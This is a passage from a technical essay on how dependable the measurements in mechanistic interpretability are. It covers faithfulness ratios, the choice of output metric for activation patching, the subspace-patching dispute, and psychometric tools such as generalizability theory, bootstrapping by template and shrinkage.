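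Averaging before dividing can also hide real failures. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on 95 prompts and 0.1 on five others, where two strong mechanisms nearly cancel (+5.0 and −4.9). A circuit that scores 3.8 on the 95 prompts and contains only the positive mechanism will score 5.0 on the other five. The ratio of averages is then 386/380.5, or 1.01. Without those five prompts it would be 0.95, so the circuit looks more faithful because of the prompts it gets most wrong.

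A circuit can also have a faithfulness score near 1 while failing to reproduce most of the model's errors. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 small is wrong on about 1% of prompts, too few to affect an average much. Zhang and colleagues checked how often circuits choose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong. With average activations, the original circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with 99.5% of the model's right answers, but only 15.2% of its errors. With activations from single prompts, its faithfulness was 0.644, but it reproduced 40.6% of the errors.

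Errors often have small logit differences, so a slight disturbance could be enough to flip the answer. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that the model had chosen by a similar margin. On one set of science questions, a small circuit in Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of the errors, but with only 46.7% of the matched right answers, so matching removed the shortfall on errors. On indirect object identification, however, every circuit they tested still reproduced errors less often than matched right answers.

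They also added 63 combinations of attention head and token position to the original circuit and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 fresh prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Neither adding random heads nor shifting the logits towards the wrong name helped as much. So at least some of the original circuit's disagreement with the model on these prompts came from computations it had left out.

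Wu and colleagues' correlations also have exceptions. On Greater-Than, the unnormalised gap first rose with the size of the full model's effect and then fell, so they excluded the top 30% of each template's range when calculating the correlation. "Largely benign" is therefore a fair description of why most scores become extreme, but someone studying errors or close decisions is interested in exactly the prompts with small denominators.

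### Circuits that score higher and behave worse

Even with a large denominator, the circuit with the higher score may not be the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four circuit-finding methods many times on four tasks, including indirect object identification and Greater-Than. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method, and checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness on 100 prompts also behaved better on 100 others. Better behaviour meant choosing the full model's answer more often or, on Greater-Than, choosing a valid year more often.

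With activations from single prompts as replacements, the logit difference favoured the worse circuit in 16.4% of pairs. The other measures tested did about as badly. KL divergence, which compares whole output distributions, favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the circuit-finding method.

Their logit-difference score was the circuit's raw margin, with no division. Dividing would not have changed the ranking. Two circuits tested on the same prompts with the same replacements are compared against the same full model and empty circuit, so the ratio of averages ranks them in the same order as their raw margins, provided the denominator is positive. Ranking by the ratio would therefore repeat these mistakes.

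Most of the mistakes were small. When the wrong circuit was chosen using KL divergence, it scored an average of one to two percentage points lower on the test than the better circuit, a difference of one to two prompts out of 100. Many of these pairs may have been nearly tied, with chance deciding which circuit did better. The worse circuit looked better on all three measures in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of those it scored at least five points lower on the test. The behavioural test also replaced activations outside the circuit, so it doesn't show how the circuit's components behave in the intact model.

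The choice of replacement activations could distort the results much more. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by randomly swapping edges in published ones. On Greater-Than, KL divergence favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from single prompts and in 53.4% when they were zeros, where the average loss was 25.5 points. They attribute this to the remaining components receiving inputs they would never get in the intact model. To test this, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits in 100 wrongly ranked pairs. This corrected the ranking in 96, on new prompts as well. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which makes a correction easier to find, but in 60 pairs restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

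### Areas under the faithfulness curve

The MIB benchmark reports two areas because researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes: to find circuits that do the task well and to find circuits that match the full model. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

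CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio (higher is better) and CMD for integrated circuit-model distance (0 is best).

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for EAP-IG on indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B. The two scores must describe different circuits, because if the average faithfulness is 3.20, the average distance from 1 is at least 2.20. Presumably the high CPR comes from circuits that kept only edges with positive effects, and the low CMD from circuits that kept edges with large effects of either sign. A CPR this high means that the circuits exaggerate the model's preference, probably because they leave out components that work against the right answer. It doesn't mean that they explain the model well.

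Both areas also depend mostly on large circuits. Mueller and colleagues join their ten measurements with straight lines, which gives the sizes these weights:

| Circuit size, share of edges | Weight in the area |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% (five sizes) | 3% |
| 5% and 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, which is why even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. People usually try to interpret circuits with at most 2% of the edges, but a method could fail completely at all five sizes in that range and lose only about 0.03. The faithfulness curve itself is more informative for someone who wants a small circuit.

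*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD for another reason. A method that correctly identifies components with strong negative effects includes them early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens the CMD score. This objection is fair for small circuits that contain the negative components but not yet the positive ones they counteract. It is weaker for larger circuits, because the full model contains both, and a circuit that leaves out the negative components doesn't match the model.

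### Reporting the gap and an interval

Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of averages for whole datasets. Circuit-finding methods usually score edges by their average effects, so it makes sense to judge the circuit by the average behaviour it was built to reproduce. The ratio of averages also gives little weight to prompts where the full model does almost nothing. Its weakness is that misses in opposite directions cancel. Averaging the absolute gaps before dividing fixes this:

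$$\frac{\sum_i |c_i - f_i|}{\sum_i |f_i|}$$

For the two prompts at the start, this gives 0.8/4.1, or 0.20, even though the ratio of averages showed no error. For the 100 prompts with the cancelling mechanisms, it gives 0.11, although the ratio of averages was only 0.01 from perfect.

The unnormalised gap should appear beside any ratio, because the two can have very different uncertainties. In three invented datasets of 100 prompts each, the circuit's and the full model's logit differences both have a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, their correlation is 0.8, and the ratio of their averages is 0.87.

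| Full model's mean | Circuit's mean | Gap, 95% interval | Ratio, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.56 | 3.10 | 0.27 to 0.65 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.435 | −0.12 to 0.25 | 0.47 to 1.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.174 | −0.16 to 0.21 | No limits |

The gap is equally precise in all three datasets, but the ratio becomes useless as the denominator approaches zero. In the last dataset, a researcher can still say that the circuit's average is probably within about 0.2 logits of the model's, but not what share of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. The prompts that Rai and colleagues excluded because of their huge noise floor are a real example.

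The intervals for the ratio come from a method named after the statistician Edgar Fieller. It tries every possible ratio $\theta$ and asks whether the data rule it out. If the true ratio is $\theta$, then $c_i - \theta f_i$ should average zero across prompts, and the interval contains every $\theta$ for which

$$\left|\frac{\bar{c} - \theta \bar{f}}{\text{SE}(c - \theta f)}\right| \le 1.96$$

where SE is the standard error of the average. If the full model's mean is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, as in the third dataset, the interval has no finite limits on at least one side. When the empty circuit doesn't score zero, the researcher subtracts its score on each prompt from both $c_i$ and $f_i$ first.

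A bootstrap is easier to run and doesn't assume that the averages are normally distributed. The researcher resamples whole prompts, so that each prompt's circuit and full-model scores stay together, and recalculates the ratio of averages each time. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 such samples for their intervals on agreement. They kept each circuit fixed, so the intervals don't include the variation from finding the circuit again on new data.

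The bootstrap can give false confidence when the denominator is small. In the third dataset, about 9% of the bootstrap samples would have a negative denominator, and others would have one close to zero. Cutting off the most extreme 2.5% of ratios at each end would still produce two finite limits, even though the data can't support them. Checking how often the denominator changes sign takes no extra model runs. If it happens in more than a few samples, the gap is safer to report.

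## Would another output measure be better, and what does the subtraction hide?

Researchers who worry about logit differences close to zero could instead score a patch by its effect on the right answer's probability, the logarithm of that probability, whether the model answers correctly, or the whole output distribution. These measures can give very different results for the same patch.

### One patch, six measures

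Suppose a patch lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and leaves all other logits unchanged. On one prompt, the model initially gives "Mary" a probability of 50%, "John" 30% and all other tokens a combined 20%. On another prompt, the initial probabilities are 99%, 0.6% and 0.4%.

| Effect of the patch | "Mary" starts at 50% | "Mary" starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −1 | −1 |
| Log-odds of "Mary" against all other tokens | −1 | −1 |
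| Probability of "Mary" | −0.231 | −0.017 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.620 | −0.017 |
| KL divergence | 0.120 | 0.007 |
| Preferred name | Changes to "John" | Stays "Mary" |

The KL divergence compares the output distribution before the patch, $P$, with the distribution after it, $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero if the patch changes nothing and positive otherwise.

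Probability, log-probability and KL divergence all saturate, so they hardly change once the model is nearly certain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forbidden Facts* that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22 but raises its log-probability by only 0.01. They therefore used the log-odds of the right answer against everything else, which change by exactly as much as the right answer's logit if the other logits don't change. This measure doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison, but it also rises when a head promotes names in general.

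Accuracy has a threshold instead. On the first prompt, "Mary" leads "John" by 0.51 logits, so a patch that reduces this lead by 0.50 would not change accuracy, while one that reduces it by 0.52 would have the largest possible effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate both problems by patching GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The correct answer's rank improves sharply at about layer 15, when its logit overtakes those of other tokens. Its probability rises sharply at about layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and its log-probability then levels off. They prefer the logit difference because components add to the residual stream. A head that always writes −1 to the logit of a repeated name changes the logit difference by the same amount whatever the other heads do, but its effect on probability depends on the starting point.

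Probability is the better measure of how much a patch affects the model's behaviour. Its saturation is appropriate there, because someone using the model would hardly notice a drop from 99% to 97%. The logit difference is more useful for comparing what components contribute.

### Harmful heads that probability misses

Zhang and Nanda tested whether patching would find the two heads in GPT-2 small that work against the correct name in indirect object identification. They restored one head at a time on counterfactual prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

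On the counterfactual prompts, the correct answer to the original prompt had an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03, and detection required a drop of 0.027. Restoring one of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, so the probability metric did not detect that head, although the logit difference and KL divergence both did. When all the names were replaced with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and the logit difference still detected both heads while probability detected neither.

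This problem is specific to restoring activations from a low starting probability. On original prompts, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, which leaves plenty of room for that probability to rise when a harmful head is disabled.

### Where does GPT-2 XL look up a fact?

The choice of measure can also change where a computation seems to happen. Earlier research had suggested that models retrieve facts in their MLP layers at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They swapped the subject for a similar one and restored the MLP outputs at one token position and five neighbouring layers at a time. They then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

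The ratio was 4.33 for probability but only 1.22 for the logit difference. When the researchers corrupted the subject with random noise instead of swapping it, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference, so the two measures differed even on which position mattered more.

The softmax function could produce some of this gap. Suppose the right answer starts 4 logits behind its only rival. A patch that cuts this deficit by 1 logit raises the answer's probability by 2.9 percentage points, and one that cuts it by 2 raises it by 10.1 points. The second effect is twice the first in logits but 3.4 times the first in probability, so the strongest location stands out more when effects are measured in probability.

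Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it can detect harmful components and is unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Those are good reasons to prefer it for this kind of search, but they don't show that 1.22 is the true importance of the last token. That ratio also depends on the corruption and on restoring five layers together.

### The case for KL divergence

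*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which keeps an edge only if removing it worsens the score by at least a set threshold. Removing a harmful edge improves the logit difference, so ACDC always removes harmful edges when it uses that score. The resulting circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

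Aiming for the full model's logit difference instead of the largest possible one is an obvious fix, but it makes the result depend on the order in which the search tests edges. Once a circuit overshoots the target, removing a helpful edge brings it closer, so the search discards edges it would otherwise have kept. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, while the circuit researchers had found by hand scored 3.55.

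KL divergence avoids this because any difference from the full model's output counts against the circuit. Conmy and colleagues called it the "least flawed" measure they tried. They compared it with each task's usual measure by checking how well three search methods recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. In the table, 1 is perfect recovery and 0.5 is chance. Each cell gives the result for KL divergence first, then the result for the task's usual measure, which is a difference in probability for Greater-Than and a logit difference for the others. The docstring task is to predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

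| Search method | Indirect objects | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.87 / 0.59 | 0.85 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Head importance, which ranks components by gradients | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.82 |

KL divergence greatly improved ACDC's results on two tasks, but head importance did slightly better with the task's own measure every time. Head importance uses the absolute size of each effect, so a harmful component can still rank as important. Much of KL divergence's advantage in ACDC may therefore come from removing the sign, which researchers can also do by ranking logit-difference effects by absolute size. Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered harmful heads only at very small thresholds.

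When Wu and colleagues later tried KL divergence in their study of circuit variance, some probabilities in Pythia-160M rounded to zero, which made the divergence infinite. Otherwise, using KL divergence did not qualitatively change their results.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured a more common error. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the logits. In the 50% example, shrinking the patch from −1 to −0.1 reduces the divergence from 0.120 to 0.00125, about a hundredfold. Standard code computes this tiny number by adding larger positive and negative terms, so rounding errors can swamp it. They scored edges one at a time and counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off:

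| Task and model | Wrong scores, 32-bit | Top 1,000 edges recovered, 32-bit | Wrong scores, 16-bit | Top 1,000 edges recovered, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 19% | 100% | 81% | 96% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 46% | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 medium | 59% | 100% | 81% | 38% |

At 32-bit precision, the errors were in scores below about 0.000001. For a token with a probability of 50%, that is a logit shift of less than 0.003, so the errors affect which minor edges pass a low threshold but not which edges rank highest. At 16-bit precision, the errors can ruin the ranking. Computing the divergence directly from the logits, with a formula that adds only non-negative terms, recovered at least 99.9% of the top edges in all these cases.

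The numerical error in KL divergence can therefore be fixed. A more lasting objection is that KL divergence counts changes to every token, including many unrelated to the task. It also doesn't reliably identify the better circuit. In the 2026 comparison by Geng and colleagues, it ranked the worse of two circuits higher about as often as the logit difference did. KL divergence is suited to testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's whole output, and the logit difference to studying what makes the model produce one answer rather than another.

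### Which answer moved?

A logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose, the wrong answer's fell, or both changed. The four invented patches below all raise the difference from 2 to 4.

| Patch | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 84% |
| Right answer gains | 17 | 13 | 12 | 4 | 98% |
| Wrong answer loses | 15 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 94% |
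| Both move | 16 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 96% |
| A third answer wins | 13 | 9 | 15 | 4 | 12% |

After the last patch, the model would answer "the", yet the logit difference gives this patch the same score as the others.

Organisational researchers face a similar problem when they subtract the independence employees have at work from the independence they want, and use the gap to predict job satisfaction. Jeffrey Edwards, who studies organisational behaviour, has criticised such scores since the 1990s. Using the gap as a predictor assumes that the two parts have equal and opposite effects. If satisfaction depended only on how much independence people have, the gap would still predict it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the mismatch matters. Edwards recommends entering both parts separately:

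$$\text{satisfaction} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{have} + b_2 \times \text{want}$$

The data can then show whether $b_2 = -b_1$, as the difference score assumes.

His criticism only partly applies here, because softmax already fixes the two weights for the odds between two tokens. But we can't tell from those odds whether a head promotes "Mary" or suppresses "John", which would be different mechanisms.

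Separating the parts takes care because raw logits include an arbitrary constant and log-probabilities saturate. If "Mary" starts at 99% and a head adds 2 to its logit, the log-probability of "Mary" rises by only 0.009 while that of "John" falls by 1.991, so the head seems to suppress "John". Subtracting the vocabulary's average logit from each logit works better. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so raising one logit by 2 hardly moves the average, and the centred logits correctly show a gain of 2 for "Mary" and almost no change for "John". Reporting both changes and the model's most likely token would distinguish all four patches in the table.

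Heimersheim and Nanda warn particularly about patches that only damage the model. A counterfactual prompt makes the model favour the wrong answer, so anything that pushes its output towards uniform raises the logit difference. In the running example, a patch that destroyed all preference between the names would raise the logit difference from −4 to 0 and score 4/6, or 0.67, on the usual recovery scale.

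Dahiya and Blondin found that the effect of patching the repeated name in Pythia-160M reversed sign between early training and the end. The patch left the logit difference close to zero both times (+0.200 early, −0.333 at the end), so it may have erased the model's preference in each case. If so, the sign of the effect reflects only which name the model preferred before the patch.

### A repeatable effect with a disputed explanation

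Checking both answers doesn't establish validity, which is whether a score measures what the researcher says it measures. Reliability concerns only whether the score would distinguish the same things again. A dispute over subspace patching shows why a repeatable effect isn't enough to establish validity.

An MLP layer's activation in GPT-2 small is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a direction is a weighted combination of them. Researchers can patch one direction by replacing the activation's value along it and leaving the rest unchanged. They can find a direction with distributed alignment search, which trains the direction until patching it changes the output in the intended way.

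Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the value for an input of 5 along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for an input of 5, but the patch produces it by activating the second unit, which the network doesn't normally use.

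They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They trained one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream, both meant to encode which name comes first. In the table, a fall of over 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
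| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The 46.7% was measured on test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so the effect wasn't limited to the training prompts. Yet most of it depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding a trained direction that works isn't evidence that the layer normally passes on the names' positions.

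Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because a correct explanation can fail it. In the tiny network, the third unit carries the input, but when they apply the test to it, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8.

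That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than before. Rescaling it to its original length, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the output to 5. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so it doesn't distinguish the two in this network. The reply's claim that the test can fail is correct, although the tiny network is an unusually hard case because only one direction affects its output. In GPT-2 small, the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction.

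The reply's other main objection is to the logit difference itself. If a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by 50% but the answer stays the same. Wu and Geiger's team therefore treat a 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find anything. But their example starts from a tiny logit difference, whereas GPT-2 small starts from an average of about 3.5. A 46.7% fall from there would cut the odds of the right answer from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer.

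The two groups agree about much of the evidence. Wu and Geiger's team reproduced the low flip rate in the MLP layer and found a much better direction in the residual stream. The groups disagree about whether an effect produced by a patch counts as part of the model's mechanism if the model doesn't normally use that route. The MLP direction is a real finding about what patches can make the model do, but the whole-layer result is strong evidence that GPT-2 small doesn't usually use that direction to identify the indirect object.

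Counting flipped answers instead of measuring logits would not have revealed the problem. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that changed the model's answers about facts, and the effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole layer. Wu and Geiger's team object that each of those directions came from a single pair of facts and probably wouldn't work on others. But the MLP direction in GPT-2 small had worked on new sentences, so testing on new sentences alone would not have revealed the problem either.

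## Which corrections make these scores more dependable?

The effect in the dispute over the MLP direction was already repeatable, so reliability was not the issue there. A simpler problem with many patching scores and circuits is that a second team using its own prompts would get different results. Psychologists have long worked on this kind of problem, and their corrections are easier to apply to language models than to people, because a model doesn't get tired and researchers can test it on as many prompts as they can write.

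### How many templates, and how many prompts in each?

Generalizability theory has two steps. In the G study, a researcher estimates how much each facet contributes to the variance of the scores. In the D study (D for decision), they use those estimates to predict the reliability of designs they haven't run. Rocha and colleagues point out that both "studies" are phases of one analysis.

Suppose a researcher wants to rank attention heads by their effect across all ordinary wordings of a task, and patches every head on ten templates with ten prompts each. Three variances affect the ranking:

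- The heads' true mean effects have a variance of 0.09.
- Some templates strengthen some heads and weaken others, which adds a component-by-template variance of 0.03 (a little more than in the earlier example).
- A head's effect also differs between prompts within a template, which adds a residual variance of 0.20.

An ordinary analysis of variance can recover all three. It produces a mean square for heads, one for the combination of heads and templates, and one for the residual. With $t$ templates and $n$ prompts in each, their expected values are

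$$\text{MS}_{c} = \sigma^2_{r} + n\sigma^2_{ct} + tn\sigma^2_{c}, \qquad \text{MS}_{ct} = \sigma^2_{r} + n\sigma^2_{ct}, \qquad \text{MS}_{r} = \sigma^2_{r}$$

Here they would be about 9.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Subtracting the third from the second and dividing by 10 gives 0.03, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 100 gives 0.09. The D study then puts the variances into

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{c}}{\sigma^2_{c} + \sigma^2_{ct}/t + \sigma^2_{r}/(tn)}$$

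| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.98 |

With one template, reliability cannot exceed 0.09/(0.09 + 0.03) = 0.75 however many prompts are used, and 1,000 prompts already reach that limit. Ten templates with ten prompts each give 0.95 with a tenth of the computation.

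A hundred templates would be better still if writing them took no effort. If a new template takes as much effort as 15 extra prompts, total effort is lowest with $\sqrt{15 \times 0.20/0.03} = 10$ prompts per template, whatever reliability the researcher wants. Five templates of ten prompts each would then be enough for a reliability of 0.90.

These figures apply to rankings. For claims about size, such as that a head's effect exceeds some minimum, anything that raises or lowers every head's effect also counts as error. Rocha and colleagues call the coefficient for rankings a generalizability coefficient and the stricter one, for size, a dependability coefficient. If the ten templates also differed in overall strength, with a variance of 0.02, the dependability coefficient would be 0.09/0.097, or 0.93.

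Analysis of variance can give negative variance estimates when the data are unbalanced, as brain recordings often are because researchers have to discard some trials. People who write their own prompts can keep their data balanced, so a more likely problem for them is having too few templates. In planning a similar study of how the wording of instructions affects an AI judge, Zhu found that three wordings would be too few to estimate the variance due to wording well.

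Leaving a facet out of the analysis can make scores look far more reliable than they are. In *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026) used a 25-item questionnaire that 1,517 students answered before and after a statewide programme. The students were in 89 groups, one per teacher, across 32 school districts. The researchers calculated how reliably the average gain distinguished between districts, first with the full structure and then with parts of it left out.

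| Levels in the analysis | Variance credited to districts | Error variance | Reliability of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts, groups, students | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.38 |
| Districts, students | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.72 |
| Districts | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.95 |

The answers are the same in every row. When the analysis ignores the groups, part of the difference between teachers is counted as a difference between districts. Patching data have a different structure, because every head is tested on every template, whereas each teacher works in only one district. Pooling the prompts and ignoring which template each came from is still much the same mistake.

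### Resampling and splitting by template

A bootstrap has the same problem if it resamples prompts one at a time, because it treats them all as independent. In the design with ten templates of ten prompts, and ignoring anything that affects all heads alike, the standard error of a head's mean effect is $\sqrt{0.03/10 + 0.20/100} = 0.071$, but this bootstrap gives about $\sqrt{0.23/100} = 0.048$. The gap is larger with 100 prompts per template, where the bootstrap gives 0.015 instead of 0.057.

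The fix is to resample whole templates with replacement, keeping all of each template's prompts together. Zhu did the equivalent with an AI judge's verdicts on short science answers. Answers to the same question shared a checklist, so Zhu resampled the 13 questions rather than the 180 answers. The resulting intervals were wide, but they didn't understate the uncertainty. Two coefficients differed by only 0.001, but Zhu couldn't rule out a true difference of 0.05.

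The same limit applies to patching studies with few templates. Three templates allow only ten different bootstrap samples. With a single template, every sample is identical, so the interval has zero width.

Split-half reliability is simpler to calculate. The researcher divides the templates at random into two halves, averages each head's effects within each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across heads. The Spearman–Brown formula, in its general form, then predicts the reliability of a measurement $k$ times as long:

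$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In the running example, two halves of five templates each would correlate at 0.90, and with $k = 2$ the formula gives 0.95, which matches the D study's result. The formula also reproduces Hung's estimate of 38 prompt formats for scores of AI preferences, about 7.5 times the five he used.

Rocha and colleagues warn that errors common to both halves inflate reliability. If the researcher splits the prompts within each template, both halves contain the same templates, and the corrected reliability comes out at 0.98 instead of 0.95. With 1,000 prompts from one template, it would be 0.998, although the reliability across templates is 0.75. Reliability is also inflated if both halves share an unusual counterfactual.

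The Spearman–Brown formula applies to averages, and no such formula exists for the overlap between two circuits. A few very strong heads can also be enough to make the correlation across all heads high, so it is worth recalculating the correlation for just the heads near the cut-off.

### Why selected edges look too strong

A researcher who keeps the highest-scoring edges will keep some that scored highly by luck. In the earlier invented model with 1,000 edges, the weak edges selected for a circuit had an average score of 0.13 on the prompts used to select them and 0.01 on new ones. The usual precaution is to select edges on one set of prompts and measure them on another, as Rai, Geva and Yao did.

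Choosing between methods has the same effect as choosing between edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried several ways of turning edge scores into circuits. They compared combinations of these on validation data, chose the one that beat the standard greedy search most widely, and ran it on test data. The table gives its gain over greedy search in area under the faithfulness curve.

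| Model and task | Gain on validation data | Gain on test data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect objects | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2 2B, indirect objects | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 2B, science questions | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The gain shrank in all six cases, by about five sixths on average. Selection would produce this kind of shrinkage, though other differences between the two datasets may have contributed.

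Testing on new prompts removes only the chance effects of the old prompts. If the new prompts use the same template, a head that the template happens to favour will look just as strong again. In the running example, this template effect has a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the true differences between heads, so the test set needs new templates as well.

### Shrinkage and hierarchical models

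Instead of spending prompts on a second dataset, a researcher can reduce the scores by the amount that noise has probably inflated them. Lord's method for gain scores did this with a single factor for everybody. Components differ in how noisy they are, so it makes more sense to shrink each one by its own factor:

$$\text{shrunken effect} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2} \times \text{observed effect}$$

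Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects across components, and the formula pulls scores towards zero because most components in a model do almost nothing for a given task. Take the three invented heads from the first section, each with four prompts, and suppose $\tau^2 = 1$:

| Head | Mean effect | Standard error | Shrunken effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 | 0.72 | −1.7 |
| D | −1.3 | 1.27 | −0.5 |
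| E | −1.2 | 0.04 | −1.2 |

Head D had beaten head E because of one extreme prompt. After shrinkage, a two-head circuit would contain A and E.

That may be the wrong decision. If the second prompt came from a template in which D produces most of the effect, shrinkage has hidden a real mechanism. A standard error estimated from four prompts is also very rough. Méloux and colleagues suggest shrinkage for circuit discovery as future work, along with penalising edges whose scores vary a lot, but they haven't tested either.

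A hierarchical model estimates the noise and the true spread together from the individual trials. Freund, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, tried this on the Stroop difference, one of the scores that had looked unreliable in the reliability paradox, but measured it as brain activity. Their 27 participants did the task in a scanner on three days, then on three more after a gap of typically about seven months.

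The usual method averages each person's trials and correlates the averages from the two periods. Some noise from the trials remains in those averages and lowers the correlation. Freund and colleagues modelled that noise separately and found "near maximal" test-retest reliability in many regions at the front and top of the brain, which the usual method had failed to show.

The noise remains, though, as uncertainty about the reliability. Freund and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hierarchical estimates were higher than the usual ones but mostly had intervals reaching well below zero. A hierarchical estimate also describes people's underlying responses rather than the averages a researcher actually has. In the patching example, the head rankings from two templates would have a correlation of 0.75 with unlimited prompts per template, but only 0.64 with ten.

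Improving the measurement can reduce that uncertainty. For their standard brain measure, Freund and colleagues used sessions in which only a third of the trials were incongruent, since rare conflicts produce more interference. They also replaced the plain average over each brain region with a weighted average that separated congruent and incongruent trials as well as possible. The weighting suppressed variation between trials and made the estimates of individual differences significantly more precise.

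Redesigning a conflict task helps rank people only if it increases the differences between them or reduces noise. A bigger average effect isn't enough by itself, because everyone's effect could grow by the same amount. Nanda's advice to run every pair of names both ways round is a way to reduce noise.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

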